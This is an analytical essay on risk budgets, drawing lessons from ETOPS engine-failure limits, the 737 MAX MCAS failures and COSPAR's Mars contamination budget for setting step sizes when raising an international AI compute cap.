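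The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains in *AMC 20-6 rev. 2* how it chose an acceptable chance of both engines failing independently, for diversions of up to 180 minutes. It started from about 0.3 fatal accidents per million flight hours and allotted 1% of them to this cause, which gives 3 × 10^-9 per hour. The 180-minute figure in the table is just below this. As with the 10^-9 limit, the total came from accident data, while the percentage was a convention EASA took from earlier practice.

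For longer diversions, EASA requires 10^-9 and uses a more detailed formula. It counts a first engine failure only if a full diversion of T hours still remains to be flown, so on a flight of F hours it multiplies the simple result by (F − T)/F. With a 20-hour flight, a ten-hour diversion and 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, the chance is 2 × 10^-9 × 1/2 = 10^-9. EASA also makes two adjustments that cancel out: it assumes that engines fail half as often as average while cruising, and that the remaining engine fails twice as often as average because it works harder.

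European regulators lower the maximum allowed engine shutdown rate gradually, from 0.014 for a three-hour diversion to 0.01 for a ten-hour one. The FAA set a single rate of 0.01 for all diversions over three hours, so that it would not have to reassess the engines whenever a manufacturer asked for a longer diversion. Other equipment, such as the system that controls a cargo fire, then determines how long the diversion may be.

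### When both engines stop for the same reason

The formula leaves out any single cause that can stop both engines. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, a twin-engine aircraft has 4 × 10^-5 shutdowns per flight hour. If one in 1,000 of these shutdowns had a cause that also stopped the other engine, the aircraft would lose both engines at a rate of 4 × 10^-8 per hour, about 17 times the figure for independent failures over 180 minutes. Even if only one in 17,000 did, the total rate would be about twice what the formula gives.

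Fuel is a common cause. In 1983, an Air Canada Boeing 767 ran out of fuel over Manitoba because the airline had loaded too little, and in 2001 an Air Transat Airbus A330 lost its fuel through a leak over the Atlantic. Both crews glided to a runway and everyone survived, which the FAA called extremely lucky. The FAA's 2007 rule requires new ETOPS designs to warn the crew while they still have enough fuel to divert, although some existing designs are exempt.

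According to EASA, most accidents involving engines have come from common causes, human errors, engines breaking apart and similar events, rather than from two engines failing independently. A mechanic who fits a part wrongly on one engine, for example, may do the same on the other, so ETOPS maintenance programmes include special precautions for work on both.

Diversions also happen for reasons unrelated to engines. FAA puts the frequency of cargo fires at about 10^-7 per flight hour, some 40 times the 180-minute figure in the table. Most cargo fires do not destroy the aircraft, but a fire three hours from an airport is more dangerous than one near a runway. The formula also omits loss of cabin pressure, which forces the crew down to an altitude where the aircraft burns more fuel. A Boeing study found that a four-engine airliner with normal reserves could lose pressure in the middle of a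 16-hour flight and be unable to reach either its origin or its destination. FAA therefore extended some ETOPS rules to passenger aircraft with three or four engines, which had been exempt because of their extra engines.

### How regulators could check each stage

At the 180-minute figure of 2.4 × 10^-9 per flight hour, aircraft would lose both engines about once in 400 million hours, which is too rare to check by counting. But single engine shutdowns are much more common and almost always survivable, so regulators could measure their rate, λ, and use it to calculate the rate of losing both engines.

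For approval based on service experience, the FAA normally wants the world's aircraft of that type, with the same engines, to have completed at least 250,000 engine-hours. An engine type with exactly 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours would have about five shutdowns in that time. Five shutdowns give a rough estimate of λ, with a 90% confidence interval from about 0.008 to 0.042 per 1,000 hours. Because the formula squares λ, if the true rate were twice the estimate, the calculated chance of losing both engines would be four times as high.

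The evidence improves after approval as engenginе-hours accumulate. In the FAA's example, an airline with 100 twin-engine aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, adds 730,000 engine-hours a year, so ten such airlines add more than seven million. The FAA tracks the engine shutdown rate over the latest 12 months and asks the manufacturers for corrections if it rises above the limit. It can also shorten an airline's permitted diversions or withdraw permission for them.

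Such a limit can be misleading for a small airline. Ten aircraft on the same schedule accumulate 73,000 engine-hours a year, so one shutdown puts their rate at 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours, above the strictest limit, for the next 12 months. The FAA therefore does not withdraw an airline's approval for its shutdown rate alone. It looks for a common cause or a fault in the airline's procedures, which may be more informative than the number of shutdowns.

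Airlines had to gain experience at each stage too. Under the 1988 guidance, an airline normally needed a year with the aircraft before flying 120 minutes from an airport, and another year at 120 minutes before moving to 180. These waits were useful because flights closer to airports produced evidence about the same engines and crews that would later fly farther away.

Boeing wanted to skip this stage with its 777, which entered service in 1995. The FAA created a process called early ETOPS, which replaces service experience with design analysis and testing. The manufacturer must show that it has removed the faults that caused trouble in its earlier aircraft. EASA's version includes 3,000 simulated flights on a test stand, with the engine's rotating parts deliberately unbalanced, and three diversions of the maximum length.

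Early ETOPS approval is aviation's closest parallel to approving a new AI model, because neither the aircraft nor the model has a service record. But ETOPS engineers could draw on decades of data on engine faults, and an unexpected shutdown in service would usually leave the aircraft with a working engine. AI evaluators could use the same approach only if they had frequent, harmless failures whose rate predicted the rate of catastrophes. They have no established formula for calculating one rate from the other.

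### More flights at the same rate

If the accident rate stays constant, the number of accidents grows with traffic, just as it grows with the number of reactors. At 5% growth a year, traffic doubles in about 14 years, so the accident rate has to halve in that time to keep the number of accidents constant.

ETOPS flights are an extreme case. According to the FAA, they rose from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, roughly a thirtyfold increase, while the engine shutdown rate fell by more than half. Halving that rate cuts the chance of two independent failures to a quarter. If the lengths of flights and diversions didn't change, the expected number of double failures still rose about sevenfold.

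In the 1990s, American officials worried about the same effect across all air traffic. In February 1997, a White House commission led by Vice President Al Gore cited a Boeing projection that growing traffic would lead to almost one airliner crash a week worldwide by 2015 unless the accident rate fell. The commission called on government and industry to reduce the rate of fatal accidents by a factor of five within ten years.

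If traffic had grown by 50% in that decade, a fivefold reduction in the accident rate would have cut the number of accidents by 70%. The goal covered accidents from all causes, whereas the 10^-9 limit applies only to failures of aircraft systems. If those failures caused just a tenth of accidents, improving the systems could not have met the goal alone.

The FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to cut the fatal accident rate by 80%. The team studied past accidents to find the most common causes and agreed on remedies, such as equipment that warns pilots when they are about to fly into a hillside. It later reported that the risk of death on American commercial flights had fallen by 83% between 1998 and 2008. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the target, because airlines were also replacing old aircraft, and fatal accidents were already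 so rare that a few could change the rate.

Between the Colgan Air crash of February 2009 and January 2025, no accident on an American passenger airliner killed more than one person. That month, an airliner collided with an Army helicopter near Washington, killing all 67 people in the two aircraft.

The limit for aircraft systems stayed at 10^-9 as flying became safer. Regulators reduced accidents mostly by other means. Repeating the original derivation with EASA's figure of 0.3 fatal accidents per million hours would give a limit of 3 × 10^-10, less than a third of the present one, though EASA's rate and the one used originally may not count quite the same accidents.

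### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically lowered the nose when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a false reading from one sensor could make MCAS push the nose down unnecessarily.

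Boeing's safety assessment classified this as a "major" failure condition in normal flight, assuming that pilots would recognise the problem and counteract it within about four seconds. The table of severities above permits a major failure condition to be about 10,000 times as frequent as a catastrophic one. The classification also avoided the rule against single failures, which would have prohibited a design that depended on one sensor.

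Suppose a sensor gives a seriously false reading once in 100,000 flight hours. If pilots always recover, such readings cause no crashes. If they fail to recover one time in 100, such readings cause crashes at a rate of 10^-7 per hour, a hundred times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. A better estimate of the sensor's reliability would not reveal this difference, which depends on the pilots. The per-step risk of an AI model includes a similar factor, the chance that people notice a dangerous model and stop it in time.

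Boeing had evidence against its assumption from a 2012 simulator test, in which one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing later allowed MCAS to move the tail about four times as far in one activation as originally planned.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The program repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots dealt with several other warnings. The captain countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA reminded pilots how to switch off the motor that moved the tail, and let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In an internal analysis that December, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime without a correction. A second aircraft,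 flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed on 10 March 2019 after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people.

By then, the 737 MAX had made fewer than a million flights. Even if the average flight had lasted three hours, two crashes would mean a rate of more than 6 × 10^-7 per flight hour, over 600 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft. The FAA allowed it to return to service in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once for each event.

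The following month, Congress passed a law requiring the FAA to demand clearer documentation of failures and of how long pilots take to respond. The FAA included this requirement in its 2024 guidance. A manufacturer that counts on pilots to prevent an accident should now base its assumptions on service experience and studies of crew behavior, and consider how much information the pilots have and how complicated their task is.

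## Mars missions: a contamination limit divided among countries

A spacecraft built on Earth can carry living microbes to Mars. In the early 1960s, biologists worried that these microbes might multiply there before anyone had properly searched for Martian life, and that later instruments would then find life from Earth. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, eventually set a risk budget, which limited the total probability of contamination from all countries' missions until a fixed date. COSPAR kept this budget until 1984.

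### From a limit per spacecraft to a total

COSPAR's first limits, in 1964, applied to individual spacecraft. The chance that a lander carried even one living microbe had to be below 10^-4. A flyby spacecraft or orbiter did not have to be sterile, but its chance of accidentally hitting Mars could be at most 3 × 10^-5.

*Contamination of Mars* (Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg, 1967) describes how a study group arrived at the figure for landers. The astronomer Carl Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman had supplied a formula, and each member gave a best estimate for every quantity in it. The group calculated the result, discussed it and repeated the exercise until it settled on 10^-4. Four of the nine members were American, and the only Soviet member was ill and missed the discussion.

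Limits of this kind do not restrict the number of flights. In 1969, COSPAR therefore limited the total probability of contaminating a planet to 10^-3 during the "period of biological exploration", which ran from 1968 to 1988. The idea was that biologists would finish their search for life within a finite period, so the limit only had to last that long.

The total of 10^-3 can't be compared directly with the 1964 limit of 10^-4, because the total applies to the chance of contaminating Mars, while the 1964 limit applied to the chance that a lander carried a live microbe. Sagan and Coleman assumed that a microbe on the Martian surface had a 1% chance of surviving and spreading. On that assumption, a lander that just met the 1964 limit had at most a 10^-6 chance of contaminating Mars, since a microbe aboard might also die on the way or never get out. A thousand such landers would have fitted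 within the total.

### Shares for countries and missions

COSPAR divided the total among the countries that launched spacecraft. Meltzer (2011), in *When Biospheres Collide*, a history of NASA's work on contamination, lists the shares:

| Country | Highest probability of contaminating a planet |
|---|---|
| United States | 4.4 × 10^-4 |
| Soviet Union | 4.4 × 10^-4 |
| All other countries together | 1.2 × 10^-4 |
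| Total | 10^-3 |

Each country divided its share among its own missions. NASA's planetary quarantine officer did this by considering the type of mission and how many similar ones would probably follow. A contractor, Exotech Systems, tracked the risk from past flights and the risk reserved for future ones. The officer first allowed a risk of 7.2 × 10^-5 for each of the two Viking missions, which landed on Mars in 1976, and later raised the total for the pair to 2 × 10^-4. The two missions then had 45% of the American share, or a fifth of the allowance for the whole world.

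According to Meltzer, the officer raised Viking's allowance because earlier Mariner missions to Mars had succeeded. A success can free part of a risk budget only if it shows that a risk was lower than estimated. Suppose an officer has a budget of 2 × 10^-4 for two flights and reserves half for each. If engineers discover that the first flight's risk is only 2 × 10^-5, the officer can give the remaining 8 × 10^-5 of its share to the second. But if the first flight's risk is 10^-4 and the flight goes well, it has still used its whole share. If the officer then gives that share to the second flight, the total risk allowed is 3 × 10^-4, or 1.5 times the budget. Likewise, the risk taken in a compute step still counts toward the total when the step causes no harm.

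Viking seems to have needed only about 6% of the allowance the officer had reserved for it. *New methodology for assessing the probability of contaminating Mars* put the chance of contamination at 6 × 10^-6 for each of the two landers.

### How many missions to plan for

To turn a total into a limit for each mission, planners have to know how many missions there will be. The National Academies' *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection* (2006) gives two early assumptions. Sagan and Coleman expected 60 landers and 30 flybys or orbiters, which would carry out 1,200 biological experiments. They gave half of the total to each group, which comes to about 8 × 10^-6 for each lander and 1.7 × 10^-5 for each of the others. A 1967 study by Light and colleagues assumed 64 flights between 1966 and 2000. With equal shares, each flight could have a risk of

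10^-3 ÷ 64 ≈ 1.6 × 10^-5

The table shows what happens if every flight uses this allowance but the number of flights is different.

| Flights | Total risk at 1.6 × 10^-5 each | Equal share that would keep the total at 10^-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.4 × 10^-3 | 4.2 × 10^-5 |
| 64 | 1 × 10^-3 | 1.6 × 10^-5 |
| 128 | 2 × 10^-3 | 0.8 × 10^-5 |
| 640 | 10 × 10^-3 | 0.16 × 10^-5 |

Countries launched about two dozen spacecraft towards Mars in those years. Planners who expected 64 would have held each one to a limit more than twice as strict as necessary. Underestimating the number of flights is worse, because early flights use up allowance that later ones need. If 40 flights had each used 1.6 × 10^-5 and planners then found that 80 more were coming instead of 24, the allowance for each of the 80 would have been only 4.7 × 10^-6, less than a third of what each earlier flight had used.

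Even the figure of 60 landers conflicted with the rest of Sagan and Coleman's calculation. *A Critique of Current Spacecraft Sterilization Standards*, written after a NASA meeting in December 1965, lists their inputs. They wanted 1,200 successful experiments, with 20 experiments on each lander, which would take 60 landers if every experiment succeeded. But they also assumed that each experiment had about a 9% chance of working and finding suitable conditions, so 1,200 successes would take about 670 landers.

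COSPAR's 1964 limits had a similar problem. If a total risk of 10^-3 is split equally between landers and other spacecraft, the limits are consistent with about 555 lander launches but only 17 flybys and orbiters, which is odd because every lander needs a carrier spacecraft that could itself hit Mars. The critique proposed 30 spacecraft of each kind as more realistic and recalculated the limits. This raised the permitted chance of a living microbe aboard a lander about seventeenfold, to 1.7 × 10^-3, and cut the limit on accidental impacts by almost half. The critique also found that Sagan and Coleman had used the wrong kind of logarithm, and that their allowance of 2 × 10^-4 for a lander should have been 0.75 × 10^-4.

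### The weak factor in the estimate

A mission team had to show that its spacecraft would stay within its allowance. The estimate was a product:

P(contamination) ≈ N × R × S × I × L × G

- N is the number of microbes on the spacecraft before sterilisation.
- R is the fraction that survives sterilisation.
- S is the chance that a microbe survives the journey and the entry into the atmosphere.
- I is the chance that the spacecraft reaches the surface.
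- L is the chance that a microbe gets out of the spacecraft.
- G is the chance that a released microbe multiplies on Mars.

Engineers could measure the effect of sterilisation directly. They heated bacterial spores, which are dormant and very hardy, and recorded how long it took to kill 90% of them. At 125°C, this took 10 to 30 minutes for spores on bare metal and 210 to 300 minutes for spores sealed inside plastic. NASA's standard for Viking was a reduction from 300,000 surface spores to 30, a factor of 10,000. Each 90% kill reduces the number tenfold, so this reduction requires four of them, which would take up to 20 hours at 125°C for sealed spores. Halving a lander's allowance would have added no more than about 90 minutes.

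Each extra period of heating kills another 90% of the remaining microbes, so in theory heating can deal with even a very pessimistic count. The critique calculated that 15 periods would be enough for a 2,000-pound lander made entirely of garden soil. In practice, the heat was hard on the equipment. A Viking manager told Meltzer that the team could buy almost nothing off the shelf and had to develop every component anew. Steg and Cornell, in *Biological Losses and the Quarantine Policy for Mars*, weighed contamination against the scientific data lost when missions fail to collect it, and suggested that the limits might be too strict if meeting them delayed exploration.

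The number of microbes was less certain, with estimates for a lander like Viking ranging from 100,000 to a billion. Technicians counted the colonies that grew in a laboratory dish over three days, and such methods can miss up to 99% of the microbes in a population.

Nobody had measured G, the chance of growth. In the early 1960s, L. D. Jaffe of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory estimated it at close to 1, because some terrestrial organisms had survived in simulated Martian conditions. Sagan and Coleman used 10^-2. In 1978, after Viking had found a dry surface with signs of strong oxidants, a National Academies committee proposed less than 10^-10 near the surface, 10^-8 deeper down and 10^-7 at the polar caps. Estimates made between 1964 and 1978 differed by a factor of up to ten billion.

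A sample calculation in the National Academies' *Assessment of the 1978 Report* (1992) shows how much depended on this one factor. The calculation gives the number of microbes one spacecraft could carry if it used the entire 10^-3, assuming that a microbe had roughly a 10^-4 chance of surviving the trip and getting out onto the surface. The last row below gives the result, and the other rows repeat the calculation with different values of G.

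| Chance of growth (G) | Microbes the spacecraft could carry |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 10^-2 | 1,000 |
| 10^-7 | 100 million |
| 10^-10 | 100 billion |

If the limit for one flight were 1.6 × 10^-5, every number in the right-hand column would be about 64 times lower, which is small next to the column's range. The choice of G could change a spacecraft's allowance by a factor of billions, compared with perhaps ten for the division among countries and missions.

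Sagan and colleagues had acknowledged in 1967 that several of the probabilities were uncertain by a factor of 100 or more, and they thought this called for more caution. A single microbe that reproduced once a month could, if nothing limited its growth, give Martian soil as many microbes as Earth's in less than ten years. They therefore wanted anyone who proposed relaxing the limits to bear the burden of proof.

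The formula also wrongly treated the risks of separate microbes as independent. Harrison and North (1973), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Planetary Contamination Models*, pointed out that all the microbes would land on the same planet. Suppose there is a 10^-4 chance that Mars is hospitable to every microbe from Earth, and that otherwise it kills them all. If a lander releases 1,000 microbes, the chance of contamination is still 10^-4, but the formula gives almost 10%.

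Harrison and North made this argument about the microbes on one spacecraft, but it also applies to a series of missions, and to compute steps that all depend on one alignment method. If each mission's risk estimate is right, adding them up overstates the total risk. But if G is a thousand times too low, every mission of every country exceeds its allowance by that factor, and a country cannot make up for this by staying within its share.

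### Shares that nobody could enforce

COSPAR could recommend limits but had no power to impose them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires countries to avoid "harmful contamination" of other planets but does not define the phrase. According to the National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018), the treaty does not oblige countries to follow COSPAR's guidance or even to consult it. In *Evolution of the Planetary Protection Policy*, the lawyer Tennen describes the original requirements as self-regulation by scientists, without the force of law.

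Checking compliance was as difficult as enforcing it. The countries' own space agencies decided how to divide their shares among missions and estimated how much each mission used. In 1961, COSPAR's parent organisation had declared that launching countries should supply the information needed to evaluate contamination, but it could not make them do so. Even if someone could have inspected every part of Mars in 1988, they would probably have found no contamination whether the true risk had been 0.1% or 5%.

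Murray, Davies and Eckman (1967), in *Planetary Contamination II*, saw this as a reason not to hold American missions to a much stricter standard than others met. They believed Soviet spacecraft might already have brought microbes to Mars. They compared the problem to fallout from nuclear tests, where one country's restraint cannot protect the world from another's explosions. Suppose the Soviet missions had a total risk of 1% instead of their 0.044% share. If the United States halved its share, the combined risk of all countries would fall only from about 1.06% to 1.03%.

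In absolute terms, though, the American reduction would remove about 0.022 percentage points of risk whether or not the Soviet Union kept to its share. A country that cannot control the total risk can still decide whether its own part is worth taking, but it cannot promise that the total will stay below 10^-3.

Despite the lack of enforcement, countries have had no serious disputes about what the treaty requires on contamination. All spacefaring countries have said they will follow COSPAR's guidance, and NASA requires foreign agencies that use its equipment to do the same. The National Academies' 2018 report attributes the lack of disputes partly to favourable circumstances: few countries sent such missions, the United States led the field and supported the rules, and private companies were not involved. Private companies already compete to develop advanced AI, so a compute cap would start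 without the last of these advantages.

### Why COSPAR replaced the budget

The 1978 committee kept the 10^-3 limit for each planet. It was reluctant to recommend a value for G and arrived at its figures subjectively, which led to further argument. NASA then looked for a policy that would rely less on mathematical models. It proposed one to COSPAR in 1982, and COSPAR adopted it in 1984.

The new policy sorts missions into five categories by destination and type. Category I missions go to places of no direct interest for the origin of life and need no precautions. Category II missions mainly need documentation, because they have only a remote chance of spoiling later research. Mars flybys and orbiters are in Category III, Mars landers are in Category IV, and missions that return to Earth are in Category V.

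For Mars landers, COSPAR later turned the categories into limits on the number of spores. Since 1994, an ordinary lander may carry up to 300,000 spores on its surfaces. A lander that will search for living organisms has to meet the level of the sterilised Viking landers, 30 spores, at least for the parts that handle samples. In 2002, COSPAR extended the stricter standard to missions that enter "special regions", where liquid water may exist and microbes from Earth could probably multiply.

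In their 1992 report, the National Academies called the categories a significant step forward. They considered it futile to multiply so many uncertain probabilities, and judged the chance that Earth organisms would grow on Mars too small to matter. They still wanted clean spacecraft, because dead cells from Earth could cause a false positive in a search for life. The new limits were also easier to check than a probability of future contamination, because technicians can take samples from a spacecraft.

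The uncertain factor remained under the categories. The National Academies noted in 2006 that choosing a level of cleanliness to keep the chance of contamination below some value implies an assumption about growth. For example, an ordinary lander with 300,000 spores, each with a 10^-4 chance of reaching the surface alive, would meet the old allowance of 1.6 × 10^-5 per flight only if G were below about 5 × 10^-7. The 1978 estimates are well below this threshold, but Sagan and Coleman's 10^-2 is about 20,000 times too high. Under the old policy, an expert could see which value of G a mission team had used and object to it, but the spore limit does not state the similar judgement it relies on.

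Tennen objects that COSPAR relaxed its rules on the basis of indirect reasoning, with little evidence from Mars. He adds that several spacecraft have been lost on arrival, and that a lost spacecraft may crash in a special region even if its team never planned to go near one.

The new policy also sets no limit on the total number of spores across all missions. Sixty-four ordinary landers could bring about 19 million spores to Mars, and 640 could bring ten times as many, without any of them breaking a rule. Under the 1969 budget, each mission's allowance would have shrunk as more missions were planned, but the limits of 300,000 and 30 spores stay the same however many landers countries send.

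### A time window that restarts

The protection period for Mars also changed. It was about ten years in 1964 and became twenty in 1969, with an end date in 1988. By 2005, NASA was using 50 years, counted from the launch of each mission.

The fact that the window restarts with each launch matters most for orbiters, which slowly lose height and can eventually crash. Under the rules that the National Academies described in 2006, an orbiter must have at least a 99% chance of staying up for 20 years after launch and a 95% chance of staying up for 50. (Orbiters as clean as an ordinary lander are exempt.) If countries launched one every two years, each with a 5% chance of crashing within 50 years, an average of one would crash every 40 years for as long as the launches continued. The chance that at least one of the first 50 orbiters crashed within 50 years of its own launch would be about 92%. A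 crash does not necessarily contaminate Mars, but the 5% limit for one orbiter is a very poor guide to the total risk from all of them.

COSPAR had good reason to extend the period, because in 1988 biologists still did not know whether Mars had life and the planet needed protection. But it could have moved the end date and divided whatever remained of the original 10^-3 among the additional missions. Granting a new 10^-3 every 20 years would allow a total of about 0.5% in a century, much as restarting a statistical error budget allows more errors than the stated limit. A compute cap could have the same problem if governments approved ten steps under a total risk limit of 1% and then set a new 1% limit for the next ten.

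### Probability limits for icy moons

COSPAR still uses a probability limit for Jupiter's moon Europa and Saturn's moon Enceladus, which both have oceans beneath their ice. Each mission must have a chance below 10^-4 of contaminating such an ocean over a 1,000-year period of protection. Because the limit applies to each mission separately, ten missions at the limit would have a combined risk of up to 10^-3, which was once the total allowed for an entire planet, and a hundred could reach 1%.

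COSPAR issued a reorganised version of its whole policy in March 2024. That year, members of its planetary protection panel proposed applying the 1,000-year period to all icy worlds, with categories based on the lowest temperature at which life from Earth can reproduce. They kept 10^-4 as the threshold for the probability that a microbe reaches warmer regions below the surface, but did not propose a limit on the sum of these probabilities over all missions.

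## An international compute cap raised in steps: how large each step should be

COSPAR had to guess how many missions would share its total. Governments that raise a compute cap can choose the number of steps. To get from 10^26 to 10^30 FLOP, for example, they could take four steps of 10× or fourteen of 2×, with the last one smaller. Each step gives evaluators another chance to approve a dangerous model, which favours a few large steps. But a large step takes developers further beyond the models anyone has tested.

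### What the proposals say about risk

Finke imagines an agreement between the NATO countries and China, with a few less capable states outside it. He compares conditions under which the signatories might raise the cap. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify but has little to do with the danger. A period without AI accidents is only weak evidence that stronger models would be safe.

An expert council could judge the danger more directly. The signatories might ask it how likely human extinction is over the next 25 years with the agreement and without it, and end the agreement once it no longer made a substantial difference. (Finke's sentence has the comparison the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

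The council would then be comparing two totals, such as a 3% chance of extinction with the agreement and a 5% chance without it. The difference of two percentage points is the effect of removing the cap altogether, so it doesn't measure how much risk a single doubling would add. If the signatories asked about one doubling at a time, the council might find the added risk small at each step and approve all fourteen.

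Finke's own recommendation postpones the decision. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the signatories could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change, but Finke does not assign a probability to any of them.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with a much lower cap. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, and require approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP. A technical body would test models trained between these limits and propose changes to the limits. The United States and China could each veto a change. In an emergency, the head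 of the technical body could change a limit immediately, but only for 30 days. Going from this cap to 10^30 FLOP would take about 20 doublings.

The treaty would have no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success, experts agreed that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse were in place. They also suggest a single, globally monitored development project. They do not give a schedule of intermediate caps.

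Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and point out that other industries take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. If governments set a total risk budget of 0.1%, one hundred times lower than 10%, and divided it among fourteen equal steps, each step could have a risk of about 0.007%, or one in 14,000. Scher and colleagues do not propose such a budget.

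Two other proposals are no more specific. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, favour a halt until researchers have "justified confidence" that progress can resume without catastrophic risk, which they think might take decades. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want a substantial safety margin when experts revise a cap, but do not say how large the margin should be. None of the four proposals makes a per-step tolerance or a limit on cumulative risk a condition for raising the cap. The AI Futures Project's example of a monthly risk limit for companies comes closer, but it does not apply to increases in a cap.

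### A formula for the best step size

A simple formula shows what the choice depends on. Let Δ be the step size in doublings, so that Δ is 1 for a step of 2×, 2 for 4× and about 3.3 for 10×. Suppose that the risk of one step is

c + aΔ^k

The constant c is the risk that comes with every gate, however small the step. Part of it is the waiting risk during the review. The rest comes from mistakes that evaluators would make even about a model barely stronger than the last, for example because they tested it too briefly. Finke cites a case in which testers spent 3,000 hours attacking an AI system's safeguards, and no tester obtained harmful output in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

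The term aΔ^k is the risk that depends on step size. It equals a for one doubling, and k determines how fast it grows. One reason to expect k to be around 2 is that a larger step is more likely to produce a dangerous ability, and evaluators are more likely to miss it because they have to predict further ahead. If both probabilities are proportional to Δ, their product is proportional to Δ².

A series of D doublings takes D/Δ steps. Adding up their risks gives an upper bound on the cumulative risk:

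(D/Δ) × (c + aΔ^k) = D × (c/Δ + aΔ^(k−1))

Larger steps reduce the first term, because there are fewer gates. If k is above 1, they increase the second. The sum is smallest where its derivative with respect to Δ is zero:

−c/Δ² + a(k − 1)Δ^(k−2) = 0

Δ^k = c / (a(k − 1))

The table applies the formula to the 13.3 doublings from 10^26 to 10^30 FLOP, with c and a both at 0.1% and k at 2. The values of c, a and k are invented, since nobody has measured them. The totals count a shorter last step as a fraction of a full one.

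| Each step multiplies the cap by | Number of steps | Risk per full step | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (half a doubling) | 27 | 0.125% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 14 | 0.2% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 7 | 0.5% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 4 | 1.2% | 4.8% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 17.8% | 17.8% |

With these values, the best step is one doubling. Half-doublings have a lower risk per step, but there are so many of them that the total risk is higher. A per-step tolerance can therefore lead governments to choose the wrong step size. For example, a tolerance of 0.15% would rule out every doubling at the gates but allow every half-doubling. Using half-doublings instead would raise the total risk from 2.7% to 3.3%.

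Step size matters less than the quality of the gates. Steps twice or half the best size raise total risk by only a quarter, whereas halving both c and a halves it. With k at 2, the lowest possible total is 2D√(ac). In the example this exceeds 1%, so no step size can meet a 1% risk budget. Governments could meet that budget by cutting c to about a seventh of its value. The best step would then be about 1.3×, with 35 steps in the series. More reliable and faster reviews make smaller steps worthwhile.

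The steps need not all be the same size. Gan expects danger to rise with capability. If a were 0.025% up to 10^28 FLOP and 0.4% beyond it, doubling the cap at every step would bring the total risk to about 4.2%. Governments could lower that to 3.3% by taking steps of 4× up to 10^28 FLOP and 1.4× beyond it.

### When smaller steps do not help

If k is 1, the size-dependent risk is proportional to the number of doublings. In the example, it adds up to 1.3% however governments divide the series, and each extra gate only adds another c. A single 10,000× step would then have a total risk of 1.4%, about half that of fourteen separate doublings.

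The best step size is quite sensitive to the exponent k because k strongly affects total risk when steps are large. Four steps of 10× carry a total risk of 2.8% if k is 1.5 and 15% if k is 3. Doublings carry 2.7% in both cases because the risk of a single doubling doesn't depend on k. A government unsure of k therefore has reason to avoid very large steps.

The formula also assumes that danger grows smoothly. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that AI becomes uncontrollable at some threshold of compute between 10^26 and 10^30, with every doubling in that range equally likely. Weaker models give no warning, and the first model past the threshold causes a catastrophe. The total risk is then 10% with four steps or with forty, because if the threshold exists, one of the steps has to cross it. Governments can lower the risk only by stopping early. Stopping at 10^28, for instance, would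 halve it.

Smaller steps help if the first model past the critical level of compute fails in a way that people notice and survive. On average, developers overshoot that level by half a step on a logarithmic scale, which would put them at about 1.4 times the critical level with 2× steps and 3.2 times with 10× steps. A smaller overshoot could give them a better chance of containing the model.

Scher and colleagues argue for a low cap now because of the same uncertainty. Nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous capabilities, and a cap set too high could be disastrous. They add that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as further training, which would require much more intrusive monitoring.

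### How well developers can predict the next model

The case for small steps depends on whether tests of one model reveal much about the next. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it does so. This loss falls in a regular way as compute increases, so researchers can predict it quite well. But a regulator cares about what the model can do, and a lower loss does not reliably lead to higher scores on particular tasks.

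*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study, such as answering questions about a text. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, fluctuated, showed no trend or improved suddenly. A sudden improvement is the most worrying case for a gate, because the trend among smaller models no longer applies to larger ones.

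The results also depended on how researchers ran the tests. On a test of common sense, scores followed a clean trend in one study and a broken one in another, although the studies shared several training datasets. On a test of yes-or-no questions, one group of models showed no trend because their losses were too similar, but a group with a wider range of losses did. Very small compute steps could cause the same problem, because each new model might differ too little from the last for evaluators to distinguish a trend from noise. Evaluators could reduce this problem by comparing the new model with all earlier ones.

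The later evidence is also mixed. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reviews earlier studies and reports that scores often follow simple trends when researchers control the training conditions, but that these trends frequently fail for models from developers who use different methods. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that better scoring methods remove some but not all of the irregularity.

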